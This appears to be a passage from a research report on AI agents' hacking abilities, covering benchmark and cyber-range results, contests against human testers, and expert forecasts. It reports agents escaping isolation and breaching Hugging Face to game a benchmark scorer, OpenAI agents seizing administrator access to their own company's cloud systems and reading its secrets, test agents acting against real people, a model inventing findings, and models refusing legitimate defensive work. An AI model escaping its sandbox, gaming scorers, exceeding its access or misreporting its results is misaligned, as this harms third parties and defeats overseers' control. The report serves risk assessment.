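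Irregular acknowledges that its simulated networks cannot fully reproduce the complexity and human behaviour of real ones, that its tools for measuring how errors build up are still coarse, and that it has not yet properly tested several agents working together. Irregular is independent of AISI but not of the companies whose models it tests, and it has a commercial interest because it sells evaluations to AI companies. Irregular's *The Next Generation of Cyber Evaluations* calls the company a trusted partner to OpenAI and Anthropic, and Irregular assessed GPT-6 Astra together with OpenAI.

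### Booz Allen's kill-chain scores

Booz Allen's August 2026 index, whose score for finding software flaws was hard to interpret, also measures how far models get through an intrusion. It uses a *kill chain*, a standard way to describe an attack as a series of stages. The index has seven stages, from studying the target to gaining full control of the domain, and awards points for each one a model reaches.

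Booz Allen tested 18 models on the same company network under two conditions. In one, the agent started with an employee's login details, and in the other it started outside the network with nothing. Booz Allen scored the attempts from the network's own records, so a model could not earn points by wrongly reporting success. Some of the results are below, and each score combines both conditions.

| Model | Country | Kill-chain score | Furthest stage reached |
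|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos | US | 86 | control of the domain |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | US | 56 | control of the domain |
| Grok-4.5 | US | 55 | control of the domain |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | US | 53 | movement to other machines |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | US | 50 | theft of login details |
| GLM-5.2 | China | 47 | control of the domain |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | US | 27 | first entry |
| Qwen3-Coder | China | 9 | none |

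Four models reached control of the domain, but Booz Allen says that only Claude Mythos can complete the full kill chain. Claude Mythos was more reliable, taking control in every attempt that began with an employee's login, and it was the only model to succeed from outside the network. That success is useful evidence because AISI's first two ranges began inside the network and the error on Zero Energy spoiled the test of initial entry there.

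The result is harder to place on the ladder. Booz Allen calls the network defended, but it describes sensors that recorded the attacks and mentions no one who tried to stop them. That would put the result on the second or third step, depending on how well the network was secured. Booz Allen also doesn't say how many times it repeated each test, so "every attempt" could mean three attempts or thirty.

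GLM-5.2 is an example of how much depends on the particular network. It took control of the domain in Booz Allen's test, while GPT-5.6 Sol did not. On CyScenarioBench, GLM-5.2 solved nothing and GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 27%. One possible reason for the reversal is that Booz Allen gave the models no extra scaffold, but the networks and goals also differed, and a weaker model may do well on a network that suits it.

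Safeguards may also have affected the ranking. Booz Allen found that OpenAI's general model refused a task involving stealth, while a version tuned for cybersecurity carried it out. A low score on such a test can therefore reflect refusals rather than a lack of ability.

Booz Allen has a reason to present AI attackers as a serious threat. It sells cyber defences, including the product for disrupting AI attacks, and its report urges the US government to put more effort into both attack and defence. But its finding that one model could complete an intrusion agrees with AISI's results from April and May, and most of the other models in its ranking fell well short of completing one.

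The low scores may understate what some models can do. A Claude Sonnet model rivalled Claude Mythos when Booz Allen gave it a scaffold designed for attacks. Booz Allen had not tested open-weight or Chinese models with scaffolds optimised for them, so some may already be able to complete intrusions that they failed in this test.

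## How do AI agents fare on real networks and against active defenders?

AI agents have broken into real networks, including one with software and staff watching for intruders. In a 2025 contest on a university network, an agent outscored nine of ten professionals. These results bear on the fourth step of the ladder, a defended network, which has the least evidence. In May 2026 AISI said its tests did not show how models would perform against defended company systems, according to Help Net Security. Most of the other evidence concerns defenders who were slow, held back on purpose or were AI themselves.

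### Agents and professionals on a live network

In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) asked ten security professionals and several AI agents to find and report weaknesses in the computer science networks of a large research university, which had about 8,000 machines in everyday use. All of them started with the access of an ordinary student. The professionals received $2,000 each and agreed to work for at least ten hours.

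Lin and colleagues also built their own scaffold, ARTEMIS, in which a supervising model assigns tasks to other models working in parallel and a separate module checks their findings. They tested two versions, one using only GPT-5 and the other using a mix of models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. They ran each version for 16 hours but counted only the first ten hours. Each valid finding earned points for its technical difficulty and severity, with eight points for a critical weakness and one for an informative finding.

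| Place | Competitor | Findings submitted | Valid | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Professional | 13 | 100% | 111.4 |
| 2 | ARTEMIS, mixed models | 11 | 82% | 95.2 |
| 3 | Professional | 8 | 100% | 90.0 |
| 4 | Professional | 13 | 100% | 85.8 |
| 7 | ARTEMIS, GPT-5 | 11 | 55% | 53.2 |
| 11 | Codex, GPT-5 | 7 | 57% | 38.6 |
| 14 | CyAgent, Claude Sonnet 4 | 7 | 57% | 23.6 |
| 15 | CyAgent, GPT-5 | 5 | 80% | 19.4 |

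The other seven professionals took the remaining places. With one fewer critical finding, ARTEMIS would have come third instead of second. But its rank doesn't depend much on the scoring formula, because the same version came second when scored on severity alone and third on difficulty alone.

The agents raised false alarms far more often than the people did. Two of the mixed version's 11 findings were wrong, as were five of the GPT-5 version's, compared with about two of the ten professionals' 71. False alarms waste the time of a client who has to check them. They matter less to an attacker, who soon discovers that a supposed weakness doesn't work, though a defender might notice each failed attempt.

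The version of ARTEMIS that came second cost $59 an hour, almost the same as the $60 for a professional on an average US salary. The GPT-5 version cost about $18 an hour but came seventh. Both were still much cheaper than the professionals in the study, who earned up to $200 an hour.

The scaffold made a large difference. GPT-5 ranked seventh when run in ARTEMIS, eleventh in OpenAI's Codex and last in CyAgent, the agent that came with Cybench. On Cybench, ARTEMIS solved 48.6% of tasks with GPT-5 and CyAgent solved 45.9%, a gap that Lin and colleagues attributed to chance. A test made of isolated puzzles would therefore not have shown most of the benefit of ARTEMIS. Three other agents found nothing, two because they refused the task and one because it stalled early.

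The contest was closer to a penetration test than to a red team engagement, because nobody had to reach a particular goal and the scoring rewarded separate findings. ARTEMIS tended to report a weakness and move on, whereas the best professionals more often used one to get further into the network. The contest also didn't test stealth, since the university's IT staff knew about it and let through suspicious actions they would normally have blocked. Ten hours is also short for this kind of work, which usually takes one or two weeks. People might have gained more than the agents from the extra time.

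These were also the models of mid-2025, and current models would probably do better.

*Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes a later, smaller test that AISI ran on its own cloud platform. The target was a staging copy with the same design and detection systems as the real platform but no real users or data. The models started with an ordinary researcher's access and tried to reach other people's data. They found a five-step route, which one model discovered for less than £150 in tokens, and the whole two-week project used less than £1,000 in tokens. AISI's engineers could follow the route once they saw it but called it "unintuitive", and thought a routine review would probably have missed it. AISI has since fixed the problem.

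An automated agent found the route without human guidance, and a researcher who worked with a model and approved each action also found it. People were more useful for judging results. When models only read the platform's source code, they produced the most reports of serious problems, but experienced engineers found that many were exaggerated or impossible to exploit. Reading only the source code had seemed the cheapest method, but it took the most staff time.

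When AISI monitored the automated agent's activity, a basic commercial alerting system flagged none of it, while a more advanced one correctly identified some of the agent's aggressive behaviour as unusual. AISI describes no attempt to stop the agent, so the test shows that defenders could have noticed it, but not whether they would have acted in time. Like the range tests, this test began with the agent already inside the network.

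Both tests suggest that models can find unplanned weaknesses in systems in real use. This adds importantly to the evidence from ranges, because *When AI leaves the lab*, a UK government article on a similar trial, cautions that high benchmark scores don't necessarily carry over to real-world use.

### Real intrusions, with and without human direction

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that attackers had used its Claude Code software against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The attackers succeeded in a handful of cases, and Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work.

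People chose the targets and approved the most important steps, such as moving from scouting to attack and deciding which data to take. *BlueSTAR* (2026), a paper on automated cyber defence, puts the number of human decision points at four to six. In one sequence Anthropic describes, the AI worked for one to four hours and its operator for two to ten minutes.

The share of the work done by AI is a poor measure of autonomy. An attacker could have left the operators out with little effect if they approved whatever the AI proposed, but if they often corrected it, their 10 to 20% of the work may have decided whether an intrusion succeeded. Anthropic's evidence suggests that they often corrected it. Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, for instance by reporting login details that didn't work, so the operators had to check its results. Anthropic considered this an obstacle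 to fully autonomous attacks. The campaign therefore falls short of the definition of autonomy used for the ladder, even though most of the work was automatic.

There are other reasons to be cautious about the account. Anthropic names no victims and publishes no technical traces that other security teams could use to check its findings. As an AI company, it also has an interest in how powerful its product looks and how vigilant it appears to the public. "A handful" out of 30 is a modest success rate, and Anthropic doesn't report how many attacks defenders blocked.

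Anthropic does not say whether any victim noticed the intrusion. It detected the activity on its own service in mid-September, then banned the accounts and notified the affected organisations. This kind of monitoring would not catch an attacker who runs an open-weight model on private computers, because no supplier is watching.

No human directed the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures how well they can exploit software weaknesses, and some of the tasks were accidentally impossible. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), roughly 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from each other found a way to communicate. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face. METR concluded that they did so mainly to learn how the benchmark's automatic scorer worked,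 so that they could get passing marks on impossible tasks.

So the agents chose their own target, which is more than the ladder requires. OpenAI says the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and took full control of at least one (Axios, *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, 2026). They also obtained login details and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. The attack used GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model, which OpenAI identified as the main driver. GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every attempt at Zero Energy, so either the research model was considerably stronger or hundreds of agents working together could do more than one agent alone.

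According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company's AI system for sorting security alerts first revealed the intrusion, but by then the agents had spread through several internal systems over a weekend. The company dates the detection only to the week of 13 July. METR dates the start of the attack to 11 July, while Hugging Face's own timeline begins on 9 July, as Forlini (2026) reports in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*. The delay was therefore at least about two days by METR's date, or about four by Hugging Face's.

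Forlini reports that the agents took about 17,600 actions, most of which failed, so great stealth was not the cause. SANS, a security training organisation, says there were early signs, but each was too weak on its own for anyone to escalate it. Hugging Face has since arranged for serious alerts to reach staff within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend contributed.

OpenAI took even longer than Hugging Face to recognise the attack, although it had full access to the computers its agents ran on. A monitoring tool raised an alert about related activity on 27 June, but staff let the evaluation continue. Forlini, citing Reuters, writes that employees saw signs of the escape only on 18 and 19 July, after Hugging Face had disclosed the attack. Axios reports that on 19 July other OpenAI agents gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's own cloud systems and read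 956 stored secrets.

It is less clear whether the defenders stopped the attack. METR found that activity fell sharply after many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July, for reasons it couldn't determine. Hugging Face removed the intruders' access and rebuilt the affected machines, but part of the attack may have ended because the agents ran out of time.

METR's investigators acknowledge limits to their work. They spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, to read more than a thousand very long transcripts. OpenAI could redact non-public information. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models. The main facts are still unusually well supported, because the attacker's developer, the victim and an outside investigator have all published accounts.

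The incident is the best evidence so far that AI agents can get through a real, defended network. It is hard to derive a success rate from it, because there was one victim and the number of possible targets is unknown. The agents were looking for information about a test and, unlike a red team, didn't have to reach a chosen business system or keep their access for weeks. The result also took 700 agents, so it may have cost far more than a single run on a range.

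Axios reports that Anthropic and Meta have both said their models also hacked real systems during testing before release. AISI had a similar incident in late July while comparing two ranges. It ran seven models 122 times, and CIR Magazine's *AI agents cross test boundaries in govt assessment* reports 19 cases, in ten of the runs, of unauthorised actions against real people or organisations. AISI noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July and contained the incident within about an hour. The runs had begun on 25 July, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, so the agents' behaviour went unnoticed for at most three days. Both AISI and Hugging Face were slow to detect the problem but responded effectively once they knew of it.

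### AI defenders on simulated networks

Unlike real incidents, experiments can show what would have happened with better or worse defenders. Two studies from 2026 put AI defenders on cyber ranges. Many of the same people worked on both, most of them at Alias Robotics, a Spanish company that makes the agent software and one of the defending models.

In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) ran attacks on the same networks with and without a defender. They report that the attacking agent captured between 41% and 100% of its targets without a defender and between 0% and 55% with one. On two simulated networks of 6 and 30 machines, the attacker succeeded completely when there was no defender but failed completely within the one-hour limit against the best of three defensive set-ups. On a more realistic company network, a defender running Claude Opus 4.6 cut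 the number of compromised machines by 45% and made the attacker three times slower.

The reported range leaves out a test in which Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues used their company's smaller model to defend the same company network. The attacker took 11 of 13 machines, as many as it did with no defender. The smaller model detected the attacker in a tenth of the time Claude took, but it made serious mistakes afterwards.

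The defenders strengthened the network's security settings as well as responding to attacks. An improvement could therefore come entirely from the harder network, the third step of the ladder, and not from detection. To separate the two effects, an experimenter would need a third condition in which the defenders strengthen the settings but don't respond to attacks.

*Synthetic APTs* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches et al., June 2026) reports 20 more runs on two of these ranges, a company network and a military one. Claude Opus 4.6 was always the attacker, imitating one of five known hacking groups. The defender was either the same model or the smaller one, and it had 30 minutes to prepare before the two sides competed for about five and a half hours.

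| Range | Defender | Runs | Machines compromised per run | Outcome, as the study classified it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company | Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 | 2 to 8, average 4.6 | 5 compromised |
| Company | Smaller model | 5 | 6 to 12, average 9.8 | 5 compromised |
| Military | Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 | 0 | 5 defended |
| Military | Smaller model | 5 | 0 in four runs, 2 in one | 4 defended, 1 draw |

The classification of runs is less clear-cut than the score of ten against ten suggests. Balassone and colleagues define a compromise as control of the domain or of at least three machines reached by moving through the network. They count one company run as compromised although it ended with two machines lost and the attacker confined to the edge of the network. They count a run on the military range with two lost machines as defended because the attacker took them after the defender's session had ended.

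The difference between the ranges is probably due more to the networks than to the defenders. Balassone and colleagues also conclude this, noting that the military network kept its parts strictly separate while the company network did not. In one of the runs they count as defended, the defender never detected the attacker.

The time limit is another reason to doubt that the defenders saved the military network. In earlier tests with no defender, an agent took about 4 hours to take over the company network completely and about 48 hours, spread over several sessions, to do the same to the military one. We would therefore expect an attacker with five and a half hours to do well on the first and poorly on the second, even if the defenders did nothing. Balassone and colleagues argue that more time would have made no difference, because the attackers had run out of new approaches and were repeating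 themselves. That may be true of a single session, but the earlier agent did take over the military network after several sessions.

The choice of defender did seem to matter on the company network, where the attacker took over about twice as many machines when the smaller model was defending as when Claude was. With only five runs each, the size of the difference is uncertain. A good AI defender apparently limited the damage but did not prevent the intrusion.

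Detection time is the most useful result on stealth. The attackers did not use the usual methods for hiding, even when imitating groups known for them. The defenders still took between 8 minutes and more than two hours to notice them, and in three runs never did. In one of those three, the attacker took control of the whole domain within 84 minutes.

Opus 4.6 never completed AISI's 32-step attack, and several later models are much stronger attackers. They would also be stronger defenders, so it isn't clear which side gains. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues expect the two to improve together, which would keep tests against AI defenders difficult. But attacking and defending are different jobs, so a new model may not help both equally. These tests also don't show how well agents would do against an experienced human security team, which might read alerts more slowly but judge better how to respond.

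### Can speed make up for poor stealth?

On the ladder's fourth step an agent only has to finish before anyone stops it, so a fast, noisy attacker can succeed where a slow one would have to be quiet. Suppose the attacker needs time T, and the defenders are equally likely to stop it at any moment, taking time D on average. The attacker's chance of finishing first is then

P = exp(−T / D).

The table applies this formula to three attack times. The first is the 84 minutes from the run against an AI defender, and the other two are GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest and median times on Zero Energy, where nobody responded. The response times in the table are roughly the longest time taken to isolate a machine at CISA's water utility, the slower detection times of AI defenders, and the shorter estimate for Hugging Face.

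| Attacker needs | Defenders take 20 minutes | Defenders take 2 hours | Defenders take 2 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 84 minutes | 1.5% | 50% | 97% |
| 5 hours 18 minutes | under 0.1% | 7% | 90% |
| 15.4 hours | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 73% |

These are illustrations, not estimates, because the attack times come from different networks and real defenders respond faster on a weekday afternoon than on a Saturday night. Stopping an intruder can also take much longer than noticing one, as CISA's three-month assessment showed. But the table shows why the same agent could succeed against one organisation and fail against another. Current agents may already be fast enough to beat defenders who need days to respond, but they would have to become many times faster or much harder to detect to beat defenders who act within 20 minutes.

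AI agents show little sign of becoming harder to detect. Irregular's scores for avoiding detection barely changed between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. Working faster can also make an agent easier to detect, because more attempts leave more evidence. SANS adds that agents struggle to tell real accounts and systems from decoys, so defenders who plant decoys can get a clear warning of an otherwise confusing attack.

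Low cost also helps attackers by letting them try many targets. Even if each attempt had only a 1.5% chance of success, 50 independent attempts would have about a 53% chance of at least one success, and would cost about $8,400 at GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost on Zero Energy. But professionals have one client to break into, so for a forecast about matching them, cheap repetition is a weak substitute for stealth.

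It is even weaker if defenders learn from failed attempts and warn each other. But many organisations respond far more slowly than the water utility did, and an agent would need little stealth against defenders like those at CISA's government services organisation. The case that active defence is what still separates agents from professionals is therefore strong for well-defended organisations but weak for others.

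Defenders can also become faster. *BlueSTAR* notes that software already detects suspicious activity and carries out routine responses, while people still decide which alerts are real and what to do about them. That arrangement worked when attackers moved at human speed. Hugging Face used AI to analyse the attack in hours rather than the usual days, although it had to switch to the open-weight GLM-5.2 because safeguards in Anthropic's models led them to refuse much of the work. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, written with the NCSC, recommends using AI to strengthen systems, investigate threats and automate responses. If organisations do this, the fourth step will become harder to reach, and an agent that could beat a typical organisation's defended network in 2026 might fail against the same network a year later.

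## What did experts forecast, and how accurate were they?

Most experts expected AI hacking to improve more slowly than it has. The clearest evidence comes from forecasts of test scores, because the dates for several have passed and the results are easy to check. Forecasts of what AI would be able to do are harder to judge, and most forecasts of harm can't be checked for years. No published survey appears to have asked when AI will match a professional red team, so these forecasts all concern either something narrower or the consequences of reaching that level.

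### Test scores

Around the start of 2025, AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, invited people to forecast AI's results for the year. Epoch AI analysed the 421 responses with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027. Most respondents were fairly new to working in AI. Half thought that by 2030 AI would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

| Test | Score when asked | Median forecast | Result at end of 2025 | Expected gain as a share of actual gain |
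|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 57% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 74% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 94% |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 98% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 127% |

The forecasts were least accurate on Cybench, where the median was 20 percentage points too low. Epoch AI suggests two reasons, based on the few dozen respondents who explained their forecasts. Some thought the benchmark looked hard, so they didn't extrapolate from the existing trend in scores. Others expected AI companies to avoid publishing high scores, because a strong result on a hacking test would bring more scrutiny. Forecasters who were wrong only about publication may have judged the models' abilities correctly, so the 20-point error may overstate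 how much respondents underestimated those abilities.

The error also looks smaller in months than in percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in late September 2025, scored between 55% and 60% on Cybench, according to figures in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025). The best models therefore probably passed the forecast 62% at most about three months early. Scores rise fast in the middle of a benchmark's range, so a small error in timing can produce a large error in the score.

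The median forecast for SWE-bench Verified was too high. Some respondents reasoned that companies train their models heavily for this benchmark and that scores climb quickly once they start to rise. Epoch AI finds those arguments broadly sound and is slightly puzzled that scores didn't get closer to 90%. Similar reasoning about fast-rising scores would have improved the Cybench forecast, so it is hard to draw a general rule from the two errors.

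The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' cybersecurity risk from low to medium during 2025. The median respondent gave this a 60% chance, and it happened. By December OpenAI was warning that its upcoming models would probably reach High, the next level up, although it had revised its rating framework in the meantime.

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters (people with an excellent record in forecasting tournaments) and members of the public. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, it asked them to forecast the longest 80% time horizon that any model would reach on METR's software tasks by the end of the year. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. The best model's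 horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened.

On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. That was already above the public's median forecast and close to the other two medians, with more than seven months of the year left.

These forecasts look too low, though it's uncertain by how much. They are for 80% success, while METR's November figure of up to 27 hours is for 50% success. Converting that figure with the two slopes used earlier to explain the method gives an 80% horizon of roughly 4 or 10 hours, both above all three median forecasts. A flatter curve would give a result closer to the medians, and METR's newer tasks also differ from those in use in April.

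The panel's longer-range forecast looks less reliable. The median expert expected a model to reach an 80% horizon of eight hours by 2030, the median superforecaster by 2028 and the median member of the public by 2037. Mythos Preview's horizon is less than one and a half doublings short of eight hours, a gap that would close in about five months at METR's latest estimate of the doubling rate.

### What AI would be able to do

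In April 2025 Dean fitted an S-shaped curve to past Cybench scores and extended it, which some AI Digest respondents had not done. The projections below are for the best internal model of the leading US company in the AI 2027 scenario. The hacking horizon is again based on a top team of five and a 50% success rate.

| Date | Cybench | Hacking horizon | Assumed speed of AI research, compared with no AI help |
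|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 40% | 10 minutes | 1.05 times |
| December 2025 | 80% | 50 minutes | 1.3 times |
| December 2026 | 100% | 5 hours | 2 times |
| April 2027 | – | 24 hours | 5 times |
| August 2027 | – | 400 hours | 25 times |
| December 2027 | – | 200,000 hours | 1,000 times |

Dean projected 80% for December 2025, very close to the actual 82%. The projection was probably a little low, because Dean allowed the model ten tries with feedback and expected internal models to be ahead of public ones. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 100% in February 2026, about ten months earlier than Dean projected.

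Nobody has measured a hacking horizon as Dean defined it, so that part of the forecast is harder to score. AISI's 32-step simulated attack offers a rough comparison. A human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it, and a team of five might need four if they could divide the work perfectly. In May 2026 the newer version of Mythos Preview completed it in six of ten attempts, about seven months before the date for which Dean projected a five-hour horizon. But the test used a single undefended network with a built-in attack route, while Dean's definition covers hacking tasks in general.

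Dean's projected pace has held up too. The forecast has the hacking horizon doubling about every five months from December 2024 to December 2026, close to the 4.7 and 5.7 months that AISI and Lyptus later estimated from actual models. After that, Dean assumes that hacking ability grows in step with how much AI speeds up AI research, and by the last four months of 2027 the horizon doubles about every two weeks. The forecast's accuracy so far is little evidence for this later speed-up, because an ordinary exponential trend would have fitted the first two years just as well.

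Dean also used a January 2025 poll of ten participants in an AI security forecasting session. They estimated that an AI would need a hacking horizon of roughly 3,000 hours to take over its own servers in a data centre secured against state-sponsored hackers. Dean's projections reach that level around October 2027. In July 2026, as Axios reported, OpenAI's agents gained administrator access to part of the company's own cloud systems, although no published estimate puts their horizon near 3,000 hours. This was not the takeover that the poll described, and OpenAI's systems may have been less secure than the poll assumed. Even so, a forecast that assumes ideal security can predict the first serious breach too late.

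*Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (Potter, Guo and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to giving a date for a full intrusion. The researchers asked AI and security experts when AI could carry out eight kinds of attack activity without human help. Twenty-three people answered the question about getting into a network through its web server by combining several weaknesses. The researchers described a hypothetical network with a database, internal users and a domain server, but mentioned no defenders.

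Potter and colleagues numbered the six possible answers from 1 ("I believe AI can already do this") to 6 ("Never"). The average over all eight activities was 2.3, where 2 means "In the next two years" and 3 means "In 3–5 years". Experts gave the latest forecasts for working out how complex software functions without its source code, which averaged 2.7. The average for breaking in through the web server was therefore at most 2.7.

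These experts were fairly accurate. In Booz Allen's August 2026 test, Claude Mythos succeeded from outside the network, which is close to the attack in the survey and came well within two years. But a two-year band is much easier to hit than a percentage or a particular year. The sample was also small and informal. Potter et al. emailed colleagues and asked them to pass the survey on, and only 34 of the 129 people who opened it finished it.

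Forecasters expected AI to enable the most difficult exploits much later. In *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, a study from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), Halstead and Righetti (2026) asked when AI would let 25% of moderately skilled hackers develop "elite exploits" in three months of full-time work. An elite exploit gives an attacker extensive control of widely used software without the victim doing anything. Thirteen superforecasters and eight cybersecurity experts took part in this wave, in July and August 2025, though two experts answered only a shorter version.

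The study's summary gives median forecasts of 2031 for experts and 2029 for superforecasters, while its main text gives 2032 and 2030, and the study doesn't explain the difference. Both pairs now look late, and Halstead and Righetti themselves call the forecasts conservative in light of Mythos Preview. They don't think AI had met their standard by mid-2026, partly because no comparable model was available without safeguards, but they found it difficult to rule out that such a model would meet it. These forecasts concern the first step of the ladder, since an exploit is only one part of an intrusion.

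Official assessments can be harder to score than surveys. In 2025 the NCSC judged that fully automated, end-to-end advanced cyber attacks were unlikely before 2027. In British intelligence assessments, "unlikely" normally means a probability of roughly 25 to 35%, so one such attack before then would not show the judgement was unreasonable.

Whether there has been an advanced cyber attack automated from start to finish depends on what counts. People still made the main decisions in the Chinese state-sponsored campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, as the NCSC's judgement would suggest. Nobody directed OpenAI's agents when they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, so that attack was automated from start to finish. It could count as advanced because the agents took full control of at least one production server, but most of their actions failed, which could be a reason not to count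 it. It also happened by accident during a test, whereas an assessment of the cyber threat is mainly about deliberate attackers.

As of December 2026, the NCSC's judgement still fits what is publicly known about criminals and states, but it was too cautious as a guide to what the strongest models could do. The NCSC now considers risk analyses from 2025 or earlier, which would include its own, probably out of date.

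AISI was also surprised, even though it had more access to unreleased models than most forecasters. The Zero Energy range stopped being a useful test sooner than AISI expected, both because the range had a configuration error and because the models were strong.

One forecast about who would have these abilities has been reasonably accurate. In Dean's scenario, the leading Chinese company stays about six months behind its American rival until early 2027. In AISI's tests, GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, was about four months behind on isolated hacking tasks and further behind on the 32-step attack. But AISI compared publicly available models, while Dean compared the companies' best internal ones.

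### How much harm it would do

Halstead and Righetti also asked about damage from AI-enabled worms, programs that spread by themselves from computer to computer. Their study covers worms that destroy or lock up data. They asked how likely it was that at least one worm attack would cause $10 billion or more in damage during 2026 if AI had reached their standard for elite exploits by the end of 2025. The median expert said 41% and the median superforecaster 15%. Each figure was at least three times the probability the same group gave if AI stopped improving.

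| Expected damage from all such worms in 2026 | If AI stopped improving | If AI reached the standard |
|---|---|---|
| Median expert | $15 billion | $67 billion |
| Median superforecaster | $10 billion | $33 billion |

These figures will probably never be scored, because nobody showed that AI had met the standard by the end of 2025. A year without a huge worm attack would therefore not prove the higher figures wrong. Halstead and Righetti think even the lower figures are implausible, because the historical record suggests damage of around $1 billion a year. If they are right, the forecasters who seem to have predicted too late a date for the capability also overestimated the harm from worms.

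In December 2025, Murray and colleagues estimated how the outcome of real attacks would change if AI scored better on a benchmark. They ran a modified Delphi study, in which experts give estimates, discuss them and then revise them. Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts they approached took part. The experts considered a ransomware attack on a small or medium-sized business by a group at RAND's OC3 level, about ten experienced professionals.

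For each stage of the attack, the experts estimated the attackers' chance of success, assuming that they had got through the previous stage and had an AI of a given ability. The stages combine as

P(success) = P(s₁ | B) × P(s₂ | s₁, B) × … × P(sₙ | sₙ₋₁, B)

where s₁ to sₙ are the stages and B is the most difficult benchmark task the AI can solve. This is a more careful version of the pⁿ calculation, because each stage has its own probability. The experts also estimated the number of attackers, how often they would attack and the damage per attack. With ten quantities and five levels of AI ability, each expert had up to 50 estimates to make in each round.

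The experts disagreed most about quantities with no upper limit, such as the number of attackers, and their estimates spread further apart as the benchmark tasks got harder. They were therefore least certain about the most capable AI, which matters most for a forecast. Murray and colleagues used AI models to simulate experts and extend the method to eight other kinds of attack. They found that the AI systems of the time increased the total risk in seven of the nine cases, but they advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers.

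The method gives no dates, so a forecaster would have to combine it with a forecast of benchmark scores. It also needs benchmarks that models have not yet mastered. Murray and colleagues took 55% as the best Cybench score in their analysis, but a model scored 100% about two months after they published. Forecasters can therefore no longer use Cybench to estimate how further progress would change the risk. The top score on BountyBench, their other benchmark, was 12.5%, which left more room for improvement.

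LEAP asked about harm more directly between 19 May and 10 June 2026. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that the median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. Superforecasters said 70% and the public 35%. If such an event happens, experts and superforecasters thought there was a 25% chance it would happen by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2035. Multiplying the experts' medians gives about a 16% chance of such an event by 2031. Forecasters most often named cyberattacks and AI errors in critical infrastructure as causes.

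The panel's forecasts of cybercrime losses will be easier to check, because the FBI publishes a total every year. Reported losses rose from $10.3 billion in 2022 to nearly $21 billion in 2025. The table compares the experts' median forecasts with a projection that simply continues that growth.

| Year | Slow AI progress | Rapid AI progress | Growth continues as in 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $25 billion | $31 billion | $27 billion |
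| 2028 | $35 billion | $50 billion | $43 billion |
| 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion | $87 billion |

Even the rapid-progress forecast for losses falls below the recent trend by 2031. Growth may well slow, but some of the AI Digest respondents also failed to extend an existing trend and underestimated Cybench scores. Experts still gave a 25% chance that losses would reach $93 billion or more by 2031 if AI progressed rapidly. Many expected much of the increase to come from AI-assisted deception, such as fake videos and personalised messages, so higher losses would not necessarily mean that AI was breaking into more networks.

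*AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 111 national security practitioners, most of whom had worked for the US government. The Institute for Security and Technology ran the survey between 30 April and 15 July 2026. The 42 specialists asked about cybersecurity also expected attackers to have the early advantage, though they were optimistic about AI-enabled defence. With 42 people, the sampling error on a percentage near 50% would be about 15 points either way even if the sample were random, which it was not.

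Another survey question, closer to the problem of defended networks, was whether operators could detect an AI agent that had exceeded its limits, intervene and restore safe behaviour. Of the respondents, 48% said this depended entirely on how the system was set up, and 26% thought it would be difficult or impossible. The survey closed six days before OpenAI published its account of the Hugging Face attack, in which the company's slow response supported those doubts.

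### Do the errors run one way?

In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. He concluded that superforecasters and the public were the least accurate, that AI experts did better but still underestimated AI, and that company leaders were slightly too optimistic. For example, superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the two companies had reached $100 billion by July.

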